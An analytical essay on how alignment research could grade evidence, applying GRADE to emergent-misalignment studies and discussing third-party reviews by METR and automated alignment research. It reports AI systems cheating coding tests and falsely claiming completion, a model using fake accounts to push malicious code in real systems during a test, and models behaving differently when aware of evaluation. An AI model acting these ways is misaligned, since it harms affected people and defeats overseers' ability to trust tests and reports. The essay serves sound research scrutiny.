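Comments on a post can serve as quick, expert peer review, as AE Studio's did. But the organizers of a new journal argue in *An Alignment Journal* that such feedback is extremely uneven and hard for outsiders to read, and that only the most popular work reliably gets a deep expert review. This seems right, since a reader who finds no criticism under a post can't tell whether experts approved of it or never read it.

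### A journal and other review services

The same organizers are trying to fix this with the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal for the field. They first described it in *An Alignment Journal*, promising fast review, payment for reviewers, and some automation. According to *The Alignment Journal*, a board of eight senior editors makes the scholarly decisions and two managing editors run operations.

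The most unusual feature is the reviewer abstract. *An Alignment Journal* explains that a reviewer will write a short public account of each accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses, caveats and relation to earlier work. Most journals reduce this assessment to a decision to accept or reject. The abstracts could help later reviewers appraise studies, but they won't replace that appraisal unless every abstract addresses the same questions. The weakest work also won't have an abstract, because only accepted papers will get one.

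The journal may not suit the whole field. One reader of *An Alignment Journal* argued that most key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether speculative philosophy would be welcome. The organizers replied that they were still debating the scope and invited someone to compile a list of papers that would support including it.

Another option is to review work wherever it appears. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research it doesn't publish, was considering this for AI safety in April 2026. Its *Team Discussion* (2026) asks whether to start a faster, lighter track for AI governance and whether to take on technical safety without duplicating the Alignment Journal. One candidate was an October 2025 post by the philosopher Toby Ord, which used published charts to estimate how inefficiently reinforcement learning scales. The post became better known in February,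 but in April the team was still deciding whether to have it evaluated. A service like this suits a field that publishes on forums, but it will have to select work more quickly for its evaluations to arrive while people are still using the claims.

### The case for informal synthesis

One argument for the present arrangement is speed. The International AI Safety Report came out about two months after its cut-off, while systematic reviews take a median of eight months from search to publication. The shallow review covers a whole field with a fraction of the labor of a systematic review. Policymakers also face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting for proof may leave people unprotected, so a rough summary now may be more useful to them than a careful one in two years.

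Expert judgment also matters more where terms are unsettled. A specialist can see that two experiments on "deception" measured different things, which a fixed list of criteria might miss. Many questions in alignment also don't concern measured effects. Reviewers can't pool arguments about how a future system might fail, or use GRADE to rate a mathematical proof. For these questions, a good essay by a specialist is probably the right form.

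Readers have to trust the expert's selection. Doctors did so with clot-dissolving drugs, and an audit later found that the experts had been years late in recommending them. Nobody has done a comparable audit of alignment research, so nobody knows how often its summaries omit or misjudge important results.

The defense is weakest for questions with measurable answers. The 2025 shallow review lists 17 outputs on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Readers who want to know how often such monitoring works, and on which models, still have to read those outputs and work out the answer themselves.

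## Grading the evidence on emergent misalignment

Researchers can measure whether teaching a language model a single bad habit makes it behave badly in general. In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that it can. They fine-tuned models (further trained existing models on a small set of examples) to write code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Many teams have since tried to repeat or explain the result, so there is enough evidence to try grading with GRADE.

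### The original experiment

The training data were 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a vulnerability. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley's team also trained control models, some on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a security course. Neither kind showed much of the effect. The second control is especially useful because its code was nearly identical to the original insecure code, so the code alone can't explain the difference.

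GPT-4o also acted as the judge. It scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence. On eight open-ended questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a Japanese press summary of the version *Nature* published in January 2026.

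The team had picked those eight questions afterward because they showed interesting behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions the team had preregistered. A reviewer should use the lower figure.

### Replications and extensions

Three follow-up papers came out in June 2025. Turner and colleagues trained small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The rate of misaligned answers reached 40 percent in a model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Chua and colleagues found a rate of about 42 percent in Qwen3-32B after training it on bad medical advice, but 0 percent after training it on insecure code.

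The third paper, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with 44 questions and a stricter grader. They also produced it by training on incorrect advice in eight fields, from car maintenance to law, and by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest when the model read quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. They suggest that training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, and that the character's other habits come with it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that other patterns had weakened, and that restoring some of them also reduced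 the misalignment.

Wang and colleagues' more realistic tests gave weaker results. A model trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. Training on text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model also became slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

Later in 2025, researchers reported emergent misalignment after training models on harmless data, including unpopular tastes in art (Woodruff) and ordinary answers with a scatological theme (Bostock). Afonin and colleagues put bad examples in the prompt instead of training on them. With medical and security examples, 2 to 17 percent of answers were misaligned, but examples of insecure code had no effect. Dickson found uniformly low rates of misalignment in open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

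Several teams tested remedies. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), training the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment rate back to 0 percent. Tan and colleagues lowered GPT-4.1 mini's rate from about 20 to 3 percent by changing the training data, but targeted prompts could bring much of the behavior back. In 2026 Dubiński and colleagues found that after some remedies, models pass the usual tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training data.

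In May 2026, Schreiber and Goldstein published the largest replication. They trained two versions of GPT-4o and of each of 12 open models, one on secure code and one on insecure code, and compared them on 240 unfinished sentences. The effect recurred in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both of two training runs, and three others showed it in one. All 12 models tested after training on reckless medical advice became misaligned, but many of the test sentences concerned harm and safety, so this behavior was closer to the training data.

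They also found that the effect usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs on code, they could stop early enough to avoid it while keeping at least 90 percent of the coding skill. But they called a stopping point safe if the model was not significantly worse than its control. As with masks, that doesn't rule out a real difference.

In the same month, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) reported that all four models tested, including the newer Qwen3.5-397B, had lower alignment scores after fine-tuning on insecure code.

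Two papers from July 2026 studied Qwen2.5-14B. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found slightly more misalignment after training on the educational version of the code than on the plain insecure version, the reverse of the original result. In another experiment, blocking a persona-related part of the model's activity during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with financial advice and at first found that 40 good examples repaired the model and protected it against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the team matched their lengths, it could make the repaired model misaligned again.

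In August, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reported a test that used prompts instead of training. When the prompt presented eight pieces of bad financial advice as demonstrations, 32.4 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.7 percent when it presented the same text as documents.

The newest study, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026), trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior. Ministral-3-14B changed most, while Gemma-4-31B changed little and Qwen3.8-27B hardly at all. On Betley's eight questions, the average rate of misaligned answers after training on insecure code rounded to zero.

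| Study | Model | Training data | Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley, Feb. 2025 | GPT-4o | Insecure code | 8 chosen questions | About 20% | 0%, original model |
| Betley, Feb. 2025 | GPT-4o | Insecure code | 48 registered questions | 6% | – |
| Turner, June 2025 | 14-billion-parameter model | Bad advice | Betley's graders | 40% | – |
| Chua, June 2025 | Qwen3-32B | Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | About 42% | 0%, insecure code |
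| Schreiber and Goldstein, May 2026 | 12 open models | Insecure code | 240 unfinished sentences | 2 models in both runs, 3 in one | Secure code |
| Costa and Vicente, May 2026 | GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Mean alignment score | 41.9 | 93.6, secure code |
| Costa and Vicente, May 2026 | GPT-4o | Insecure code | Mean alignment score | 67.7 | 95.7, secure code |
| Costa and Vicente, May 2026 | Qwen3-235B | Insecure code | Mean alignment score | 61.0 | 82.1, secure code |
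| Costa and Vicente, May 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B | Insecure code | Mean alignment score | 53.5 | 83.5, secure code |
| Nadaf, July 2026 | Qwen2.5-14B | Insecure code | 8 chosen questions | 1.8–5.2% | 4.5–8.0%, educational code |
| Domingues, Nov. 2026 | 8 open models | Insecure code | 8 chosen questions | 0.00 on average | – |

### Applying the five GRADE reasons

Suppose a reviewer wants to rate two claims. The first is that narrow training on insecure code or bad advice makes the tested models misaligned more often than matched harmless training does. The second is that this narrow training would have the same effect on the models companies deploy in December 2026. Both claims are only about how models behave. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that claims about real-world harm or about causes inside a model need other kinds of evidence.

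GRADE has no rule for experiments on language models, but starting them at high certainty seems fair. Researchers train copies of the same model on different data, so the copies don't differ beforehand as people in an observational study do.

The main risk of bias comes from the AI judge. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers and found that 26.87 percent were misaligned if a score of exactly 30 didn't count as misaligned, and 42.00 percent if it did. On another set, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge raised the rate from 3.72 to 8.02 percent. The judge's usual instructions also include the sentence "I am worried it might be harmful for humans", which could encourage harsh scores.

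A harsh judge affects the harmful and harmless versions of a model alike, so it distorts the rates more than the difference between them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) supports this. It varied the cutoff between 20 and 40, and the direction of change between two training stages stayed the same in more than 96 percent of runs.

The coherence rule is a less obvious problem. Researchers discard incoherent answers, and fine-tuning produces more of them. In Domingues and colleagues' study, the share of coherent answers fell by up to 26.5 percentage points. A gap that large could bias the comparison between the fine-tuned and original models, just as a clinical trial could be biased by losing many more patients from one group than from the other.

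Choosing the questions after seeing results inflated the first headline rate, but later teams found the effect with other questions and judges. I would not lower either rating for bias, though I would lower the rating of any particular percentage.

**Inconsistency.** Both claims lose one level because the results vary widely between models. Training data explain some of the variation, since training on bad advice usually has a stronger effect than training on insecure code. Size may explain some too, but the evidence conflicts. Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, mostly because of those above 200 billion parameters, whereas Domingues and colleagues saw no clear pattern among models of up to 70 billion. Neither factor explains Nadaf's reversed result.

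**Indirectness** matters little for the first claim, which covers only the tested models. Most of the evidence for the second claim comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, used as proxies for current ones. The two newest models in Domingues and colleagues' study were the least affected. This might mean newer models resist the effect, but the training method changed only some parts of Qwen3.8-27B and may have been too weak. Qwen3.5-397B, also fairly new, was clearly affected. I lower the second claim's rating by another level, though a stricter reviewer might lower it by two.

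**Imprecision.** Thousands of answers can come from very few independent experiments. Suppose a model gives 50 answers to each of eight questions and 20 percent are misaligned. If all 400 answers were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 16 to 24 percent. But answers to the same question resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.2, the 400 answers give only as much precision as 400 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 37, independent answers, and the interval widens to about 7 to 33 percent.

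Even that covers only one training run. Llama-3.1-70B showed a significant effect in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs but not in the other. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once per dataset, so their narrow intervals don't include variation between runs.

Testing several related models provides less information than testing the same number of unrelated ones. Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models come from four families, and two are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. Nadaf and Rao's team used the same Qwen model. Studies also overlap, because many reuse Betley's questions or Turner's data, and Betley is an author of Chua's paper. The work by Wang and colleagues exists as a preprint, a company web page and a 2026 conference paper, so a careless reviewer could count it three times.

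Still, at least three separate teams have reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, with differences far larger than the uncertainty. The first claim is about whether the effect occurs, not how large it is, so these results are enough to avoid lowering its grade. The second claim has already lost a level because its evidence comes from other models, and lowering it again because there are too few of them would count much the same weakness twice.

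**Publication bias.** Fine-tuning a small model is cheap, and a researcher who sees no effect may not write it up. Without a register of planned experiments, a reviewer can't count the unpublished ones, as investigators did for antidepressant trials. Domingues and colleagues also chose datasets that others had reported to cause emergent misalignment, and preferred the most blatant versions. But the literature includes several null results, and by 2026 a failure to replicate was interesting enough to publish. The risk of publication bias is therefore a reason for suspicion, but probably not for lowering a rating.

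### Two provisional ratings

| Claim | Lowered for | Illustrative rating |
|---|---|---|
| The effect occurs in the tested models | Inconsistency, one level | Moderate |
| The effect would occur in today's deployed models | Inconsistency, one level; indirectness, one level | Low |

These ratings are only illustrative. They don't rest on a registered protocol or a complete search, and a second rater might disagree. The first rating also averages very different cases. I would rate the evidence high for GPT-4o alone, but for insecure code in small open models, the better conclusion may be that there is usually little effect.

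In GRADE's wording, training on bad data likely makes the tested models misaligned more often, and it may do the same to current models. The second claim applies only if someone trains a deployed model on such data, so it doesn't mean that the models people use today are misaligned in this way.

### Whether to pool the rates

Averaging the percentages in the table would be meaningless because the 6, 20 and 40 percent figures come from different questions, models and training data. The average would mostly reflect what researchers happened to test. Inverse-variance weighting would make this worse by giving the most weight to the studies that generated the most answers.

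Differences between harmful and harmless training are easier to compare when the questions and judge are the same. In Costa and Vicente's study, training on insecure code rather than secure code lowered the alignment score by 51.7 points in GPT-4.1, 28.0 in GPT-4o, 21.1 in Qwen3-235B and 30.0 in Qwen3.5-397B. The average drop of 32.7 points describes these four models reasonably well but is almost no use for predicting the result for a fifth. If the four were a random sample of models, the 95 percent prediction interval for another model would run from a drop of about 80 points to a gain of about 14.

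### Studies that would change the ratings

The most useful study for the first claim would explain why the results are inconsistent. Several laboratories could agree on the questions, judge and analysis in advance, then train models of different sizes and families on insecure code, bad advice and matched harmless data, with at least five runs of each. People who didn't know which model had written an answer would check a sample of the judge's scores. If size, data or training settings predicted where the effect appeared, the rating could rise to high for those conditions. If most models showed no difference from harmless training, the claim would have to cover only a few models, such as GPT-4o.

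Gupta and colleagues found that 5.9 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes, and 4.5 percent after training on scatological data. Some of the rates that others have reported after harmful training are no higher, which is why the comparison with harmless training data matters.

For the second claim, someone with access to the current models would need to run the same experiment on them and commit to publishing the result either way. A clear effect in several companies' models would raise the rating to moderate or high. Consistently tiny differences, with intervals narrow enough to exclude an important effect, would support the opposite claim. A cheaper first step would be to retrain all the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, which would show whether its near-zero result came from the model or the training method.

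## Which medical practices alignment research could adopt

The medical practices most worth considering for alignment research are registered protocols, living reviews, certainty ratings, trustworthiness checks, shared outcome measures and independent replication. Some would cost less than they do in medicine, but hardly any would work unchanged. One careful reader can draft certainty ratings like those for emergent misalignment. Most of the other practices need more, such as a measure that several teams share, or money to pay people who check each other's work.

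### Protocols and living reviews

A registered protocol is useful only if outsiders can trust its date. Alignment researchers can already register their plans on the Open Science Framework, a free online service open to any field. The benefit can be large. Betley's team found a much lower rate of misaligned answers on its preregistered questions than on the eight it picked afterward.

A study's registration date proves less in alignment research than in medicine. A clinical trial takes years and involves hospitals and patients, so investigators can't easily finish one in secret and register it afterward. Someone who fine-tunes a small model may have results the same day. They could try twenty versions, register the one that worked, then run it again and publish the result with a registration that looks flawless.

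Researchers could avoid this by exploring freely first, then registering one confirmatory run on something they can't have tried yet, such as another team's questions or an unreleased model. A second trial to confirm the first might take years in medicine, but in alignment research it would take a day or two of planning and one more run. That run would be expensive only if a company had to train a large model again.

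A living review needs a question that meets Cochrane's three criteria and a team that will still be working on it in two years. Emergent misalignment probably meets the criteria, because the answer for current models is uncertain, new studies keep appearing, and companies that let customers fine-tune their models need the answer. But none of the field's three large summaries is a living systematic review.

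Medical reviewers mostly have to wait for new trials, but alignment reviewers could produce some new evidence themselves. If they keep the code, training data and questions from the main experiments, they can rerun those experiments whenever a developer releases an open model, much as Cochrane's CESAR study will run new AI tools on papers that people have already screened. They would label each result with its model and date so readers could see whether the effect was fading. This would require an engineer and a computing budget in addition to the ordinary reviewing. Many covid reviews stopped after one version, so a funder would do better to support one review for several years than to launch five.

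METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers, similarly found in a June progress report on its own work (METR, 2026) that periodic assessments of a whole company were more promising than one-off reviews of single models.

### Ratings and trustworthiness checks

Rating the certainty of evidence takes little extra work once someone has done the review. Raters need claims narrow enough to rate and some agreement about the starting rating for each kind of evidence. Companies currently rate their own evidence in ordinary words. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic concludes that unknown, severe misalignment throughout its models is "very unlikely". Its four lines of argument concern its earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training it actually used, and its alignment tests. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

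Several moderate arguments can together make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. GRADE offers little help with combining such arguments, because its users mostly combine studies that measured the same outcome. Raters of safety claims would also have to judge how far the arguments could fail for the same reasons.

Trustworthiness checks could work better in alignment research than in medicine, because researchers can usually share code and a model's answers without exposing patients' data. Some of medicine's arithmetic checks apply directly. If a model gave 400 answers, the share of misaligned ones must be a multiple of 0.25 percent, so a reported rate of 20.1 percent is impossible. Reviewers can run this check only if the paper reports how many answers remained after the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. They can also look for duplicated answers and rerun the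 judge on a sample. Checking raw transcripts would take longer than the roughly 45 minutes that INSPECT-SR takes per trial.

Preparing to share raw records can expose mistakes before an outsider reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. An estimate based on the first search would have been wrong, and checking the published numbers could not have revealed that the search was incomplete.

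### Shared measures and replication

Reviewers can pool trials only if investigators measured the same thing. WHO's covid group therefore agreed on outcomes with the investigators before anyone knew the results. Studies of emergent misalignment have used different questions and judges, and the misalignment rates they report can depend heavily on the exact score cutoff. As a modest remedy, every team could add one small common set of questions to its own and publish the raw scores so that others can apply a different cutoff.

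A shared test of AI models can become less accurate with use, unlike a blood pressure cuff, because developers can train models on a popular test, deliberately or not. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks. Someone would therefore have to keep part of the test private and replace it regularly, with enough overlap between the old and new questions to compare results. This work would be permanent and probably the main burden of maintaining a shared test.

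Independent replication is the medical practice that alignment research can adopt most easily, at least when the model is open. Repeating a trial like ISIS-2 would take hundreds of hospitals, while Schreiber and Goldstein retrained 12 open models in one study. A second team should use its own questions and judge, because reusing the first team's would also copy any flaws in them. Outsiders cannot test a company's claims about an unreleased model without the company's permission.

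### Navaie's code of research norms

In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University combined several of these practices into a code for alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out eight principles and a scale for scoring papers on each (0 for absent, 1 for partial, 2 for fully met). The table gives the average scores of eight influential papers, calculated from the published averages for each type of research.

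| Principle | What it asks of researchers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Radical transparency | Register plans and release code and data, or document what they withhold | 0.63 |
| Comprehensive integrity | Report failures and null results, funding and conflicts of interest | 0 |
| Evidence-proportional claims | Match the strength of a claim to its measured support | 1.00 |
| Reproducibility and adversarial verification | Have another team try to break any major safety claim | 0.63 |
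| Stewardship of artifacts | Keep documented, versioned copies of data and models | 0.38 |
| Institutionalized skepticism | Make hostile review the default and publish the critiques | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty accounting | Keep an updated register of assumptions and unknowns | 0 |
| Epistemic hygiene | Label speculation and look for bias | 1.00 |

The last row is awkward because the scoring guide replaces epistemic hygiene with "decision relevance", meaning whether a paper tells readers how to use its results. Navaie also writes that verification and uncertainty accounting both scored near zero in every group, but in the paper's table, only uncertainty accounting and full reporting scored zero throughout. Verification got partial credit in most groups, though careful checks by a paper's own team can be enough to earn it.

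Navaie chose these eight papers by hand and did most of the scoring. A second person scored three of them, and the two agreed on 83 percent of the scores. This shows that someone else can apply the scale, but not that papers with higher scores are more reliable. Navaie proposes testing that by comparing how often high-scoring and low-scoring papers replicate.

A separate pilot checked ten papers for simpler signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. One had adequate disclosure and one had complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The 95 percent interval for the share of papers citing any such check is 0 to 27.8 percent, and Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field.

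The pilot only weakly supports that conclusion, though it may well be right. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so nobody knows whether another reader would have agreed. The interval accounts only for sampling error, and it assumes a random sample. Timing is also a problem, because a new paper can't cite a replication that hasn't happened yet. Betley's paper would have failed this test in February 2025, though at least three teams have since reproduced its main result in GPT-4o. So the pilot mostly measures whether anyone checks a claim before publication. The full study will have at least 30 papers and a second coder, which should settle whether the coding is reliable but won't fix the timing problem.

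In Navaie's proposal, the duties increase with the stakes. Exploratory work needs little more than clear labels and a list of uncertainties, while a claim used to justify releasing a model has to meet the whole code. Researchers can share dangerous or confidential material only with vetted outsiders, or delay its release, if they record the reason. Navaie acknowledges that a laboratory that adopted all this alone would fall behind its competitors, and therefore suggests that conferences make some of the requirements a condition of acceptance and that funders reserve 5 to 10 percent of their safety budgets for teams trying to refute prominent claims. The second idea seems easier to start with, since one funder could try it alone.

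### Limits of the medical analogy

Unlike drugs, language models change between studies, but medicine faced a similar problem when the covid virus changed and made older trials of antibody drugs misleading. In both fields, reviews should state when the evidence was collected and limit their claims to the models or variants tested, though this leaves fewer studies to pool.

Rare failures are a harder problem because medical reviewers mostly estimate average effects, such as how many deaths a drug prevents per 1,000 patients, while a safety claim may depend on something that happens once in a million uses. If testers see no failures in n independent tests, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures a day in a model used a million times a day. To lower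 that limit to one failure a day, testers would need about three million tests without a failure, all representative of real use.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that no finite set of tests can generally certify a model's behavior when its possible inputs are unlimited, but grants that developers can meet narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. This suggests that reviewers should rate claims that a model meets such goals under such conditions, rather than whether it is "aligned", especially as people disagree about what it should be aligned with.

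Drug trials are too small to find very rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. Alignment research needs the equivalent, because pooling small studies won't reveal a failure that is too rare to appear in any of them. But one well-documented failure is enough to show that a model can fail that way, whatever the average result is.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Drug trials hide who gets the drug to guard against the expectations of patients and doctors, but the drug itself can't respond to being in a trial. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in its March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment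 results (METR, 2026).

A recent case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of test awareness from real improvement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In one, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was the cause. Repeating the same test would make the rates more precise but wouldn't settle the disagreement. Reviewers would need tests that vary how realistic the situation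 looks, and until they had such tests, they could lower their certainty for indirectness.

The analogy with medicine is also limited because alignment researchers can do things that doctors can't. They can run the same model thousands of times, change one thing in its training, and give a saved copy to another laboratory years later. When weights and code are open, reviewers who doubt a result can often repeat the experiment instead of arguing about its risk of bias.

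### Appraising confidential evidence

Outsiders can't repeat experiments on a company's private models, so readers have to rely on the company or on a reviewer it gives access to. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed the company's claim that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely as of July. The review was based only on the internal version of the report.

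Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. GRADE also separates an estimate from its certainty. The distinction matters more in alignment research because a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities will no longer hold as models improve.

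Jurkovic and colleagues could also tell readers that examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and had no way of knowing it.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions. That is reassuring about this review, but letting companies veto reviews creates a form of publication bias, because readers never learn about the ones that were stopped. The terms have since improved. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors and had no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

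Giving outside reviewers more access has not made more evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. In a companion review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

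Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, writes that companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge both the company and the evaluators. The November redactions show how far practice is from this. Readers who disagree with METR about redacted evidence can only decide whom to trust, because they can't rework the judgment as readers of the mask review could rework a rating.

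METR limits the harm from redactions by stating whether its findings depend on redacted material, and sometimes by showing how its view changed. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR published both its original review and a version updated for Anthropic's planned corrections. Companies could go further by agreeing to release redacted evidence after a fixed period, as Navaie's code allows. Researchers eventually used regulators' files to find out how many antidepressant trials had gone unpublished, and a delayed release could let someone check METR's judgments in the same way.

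### Relying on AI-produced research

AI tools could do much of the work these practices require, and some developers hope that AI agents will eventually do most alignment research. Each generation of agents would gather evidence that the next is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

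Their argument begins with tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is unreliable, such as deciding what a laboratory result implies about a deployed model. If people reward agents for research that looks right, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people can't see. Agents may also make mistakes reviewers don't expect, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. And agents can produce far more research than people have time to read.

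Bowkis and colleagues worry most about how evidence is combined. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and each of ten papers provides evidence that is twice as likely if the model is not. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is fall by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance drops to about 0.02 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten papers rely on the same false assumption and so provide no evidence, the chance that the model is pursuing its own goals is about 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 2 percent, more than 80 times higher. Every paper could be sound by its own standards and the combined estimate would still be wrong. Agents that share training data and weights are likely to share assumptions too.

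Bowkis and colleagues argue that science's self-correction works where mistakes are safe to discover. Physicists, for example, believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments changed their minds. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

Others expect that training agents on a growing number of checkable tasks will also make them good at the uncheckable ones. Models already write well, for example, though nobody can define good writing exactly. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can recognize good writing, and that the worry is about tasks where they can't recognize a good answer. Another proposal is to split a hard judgment into parts that people can check, for instance by having two agents debate it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this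 may help but find that existing methods have no good way to recombine parts whose errors are related.

The argument by Bowkis and colleagues is mostly theoretical, and the current failures it cites are fairly easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and in 29 percent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. The paper also doesn't establish that agents make more hidden errors than people. The evidence from medical reviews is mixed. In Gartlehner's study, AI extraction with a human check was slightly more accurate than extraction by people alone. In Huotala's screening study, the models agreed closely but missed many eligible papers, which is the kind of shared error that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

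It therefore seems reasonable to let agents search, extract data and rerun experiments, since people can check samples of that work, but to be much slower to let them decide what the evidence implies. Reviewers should record which model produced each study and give ten studies by the same agent much less weight than ten independent ones.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new pieces that people could read. They would score the condensed version by whether a second agent could predict the original conclusions from it. That would test whether the summary was faithful, but a summary that repeated a mistake shared by the original papers would still score perfectly.

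### Objections to formal grading

Formal rules might slow the field down. Navaie asks whether compulsory registration and strict standards of proof could deter exploratory research or create paperwork without enough benefit, and leaves the answer to later studies. The concern is serious when a developer may replace a model before a review of it is finished. It applies much less to claims that a company uses to justify a release, where a delay may be worthwhile, and hardly at all to people trying out new ideas, because Navaie's code places few requirements on them.

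More worryingly, researchers might do whatever earns a good score. Nine of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot discussed their limitations, which takes a few paragraphs, but none of the eight in the other sample had the structured list of unknowns that the code asks for. If conferences required the list, many authors would probably produce an empty one. Navaie's defenses include random audits and a lottery to choose which important claims an outside team will try to reproduce. These should catch missing data and results that don't replicate, but are less likely to catch a test that measures the wrong thing.

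Grading could also change which questions people study. Emergent misalignment is easy to grade partly because anyone can fine-tune a small model and count the bad answers. Whether a future model would hide its goals may matter more, but evidence about it will be indirect for a long time and will get low ratings. If funders treated a low rating as a criticism of the researchers, they would push people toward questions that are easier to test. In GRADE, a low rating means that the evidence is weak, not that the question is unimportant, and an important question with weak evidence is often the best one to fund.
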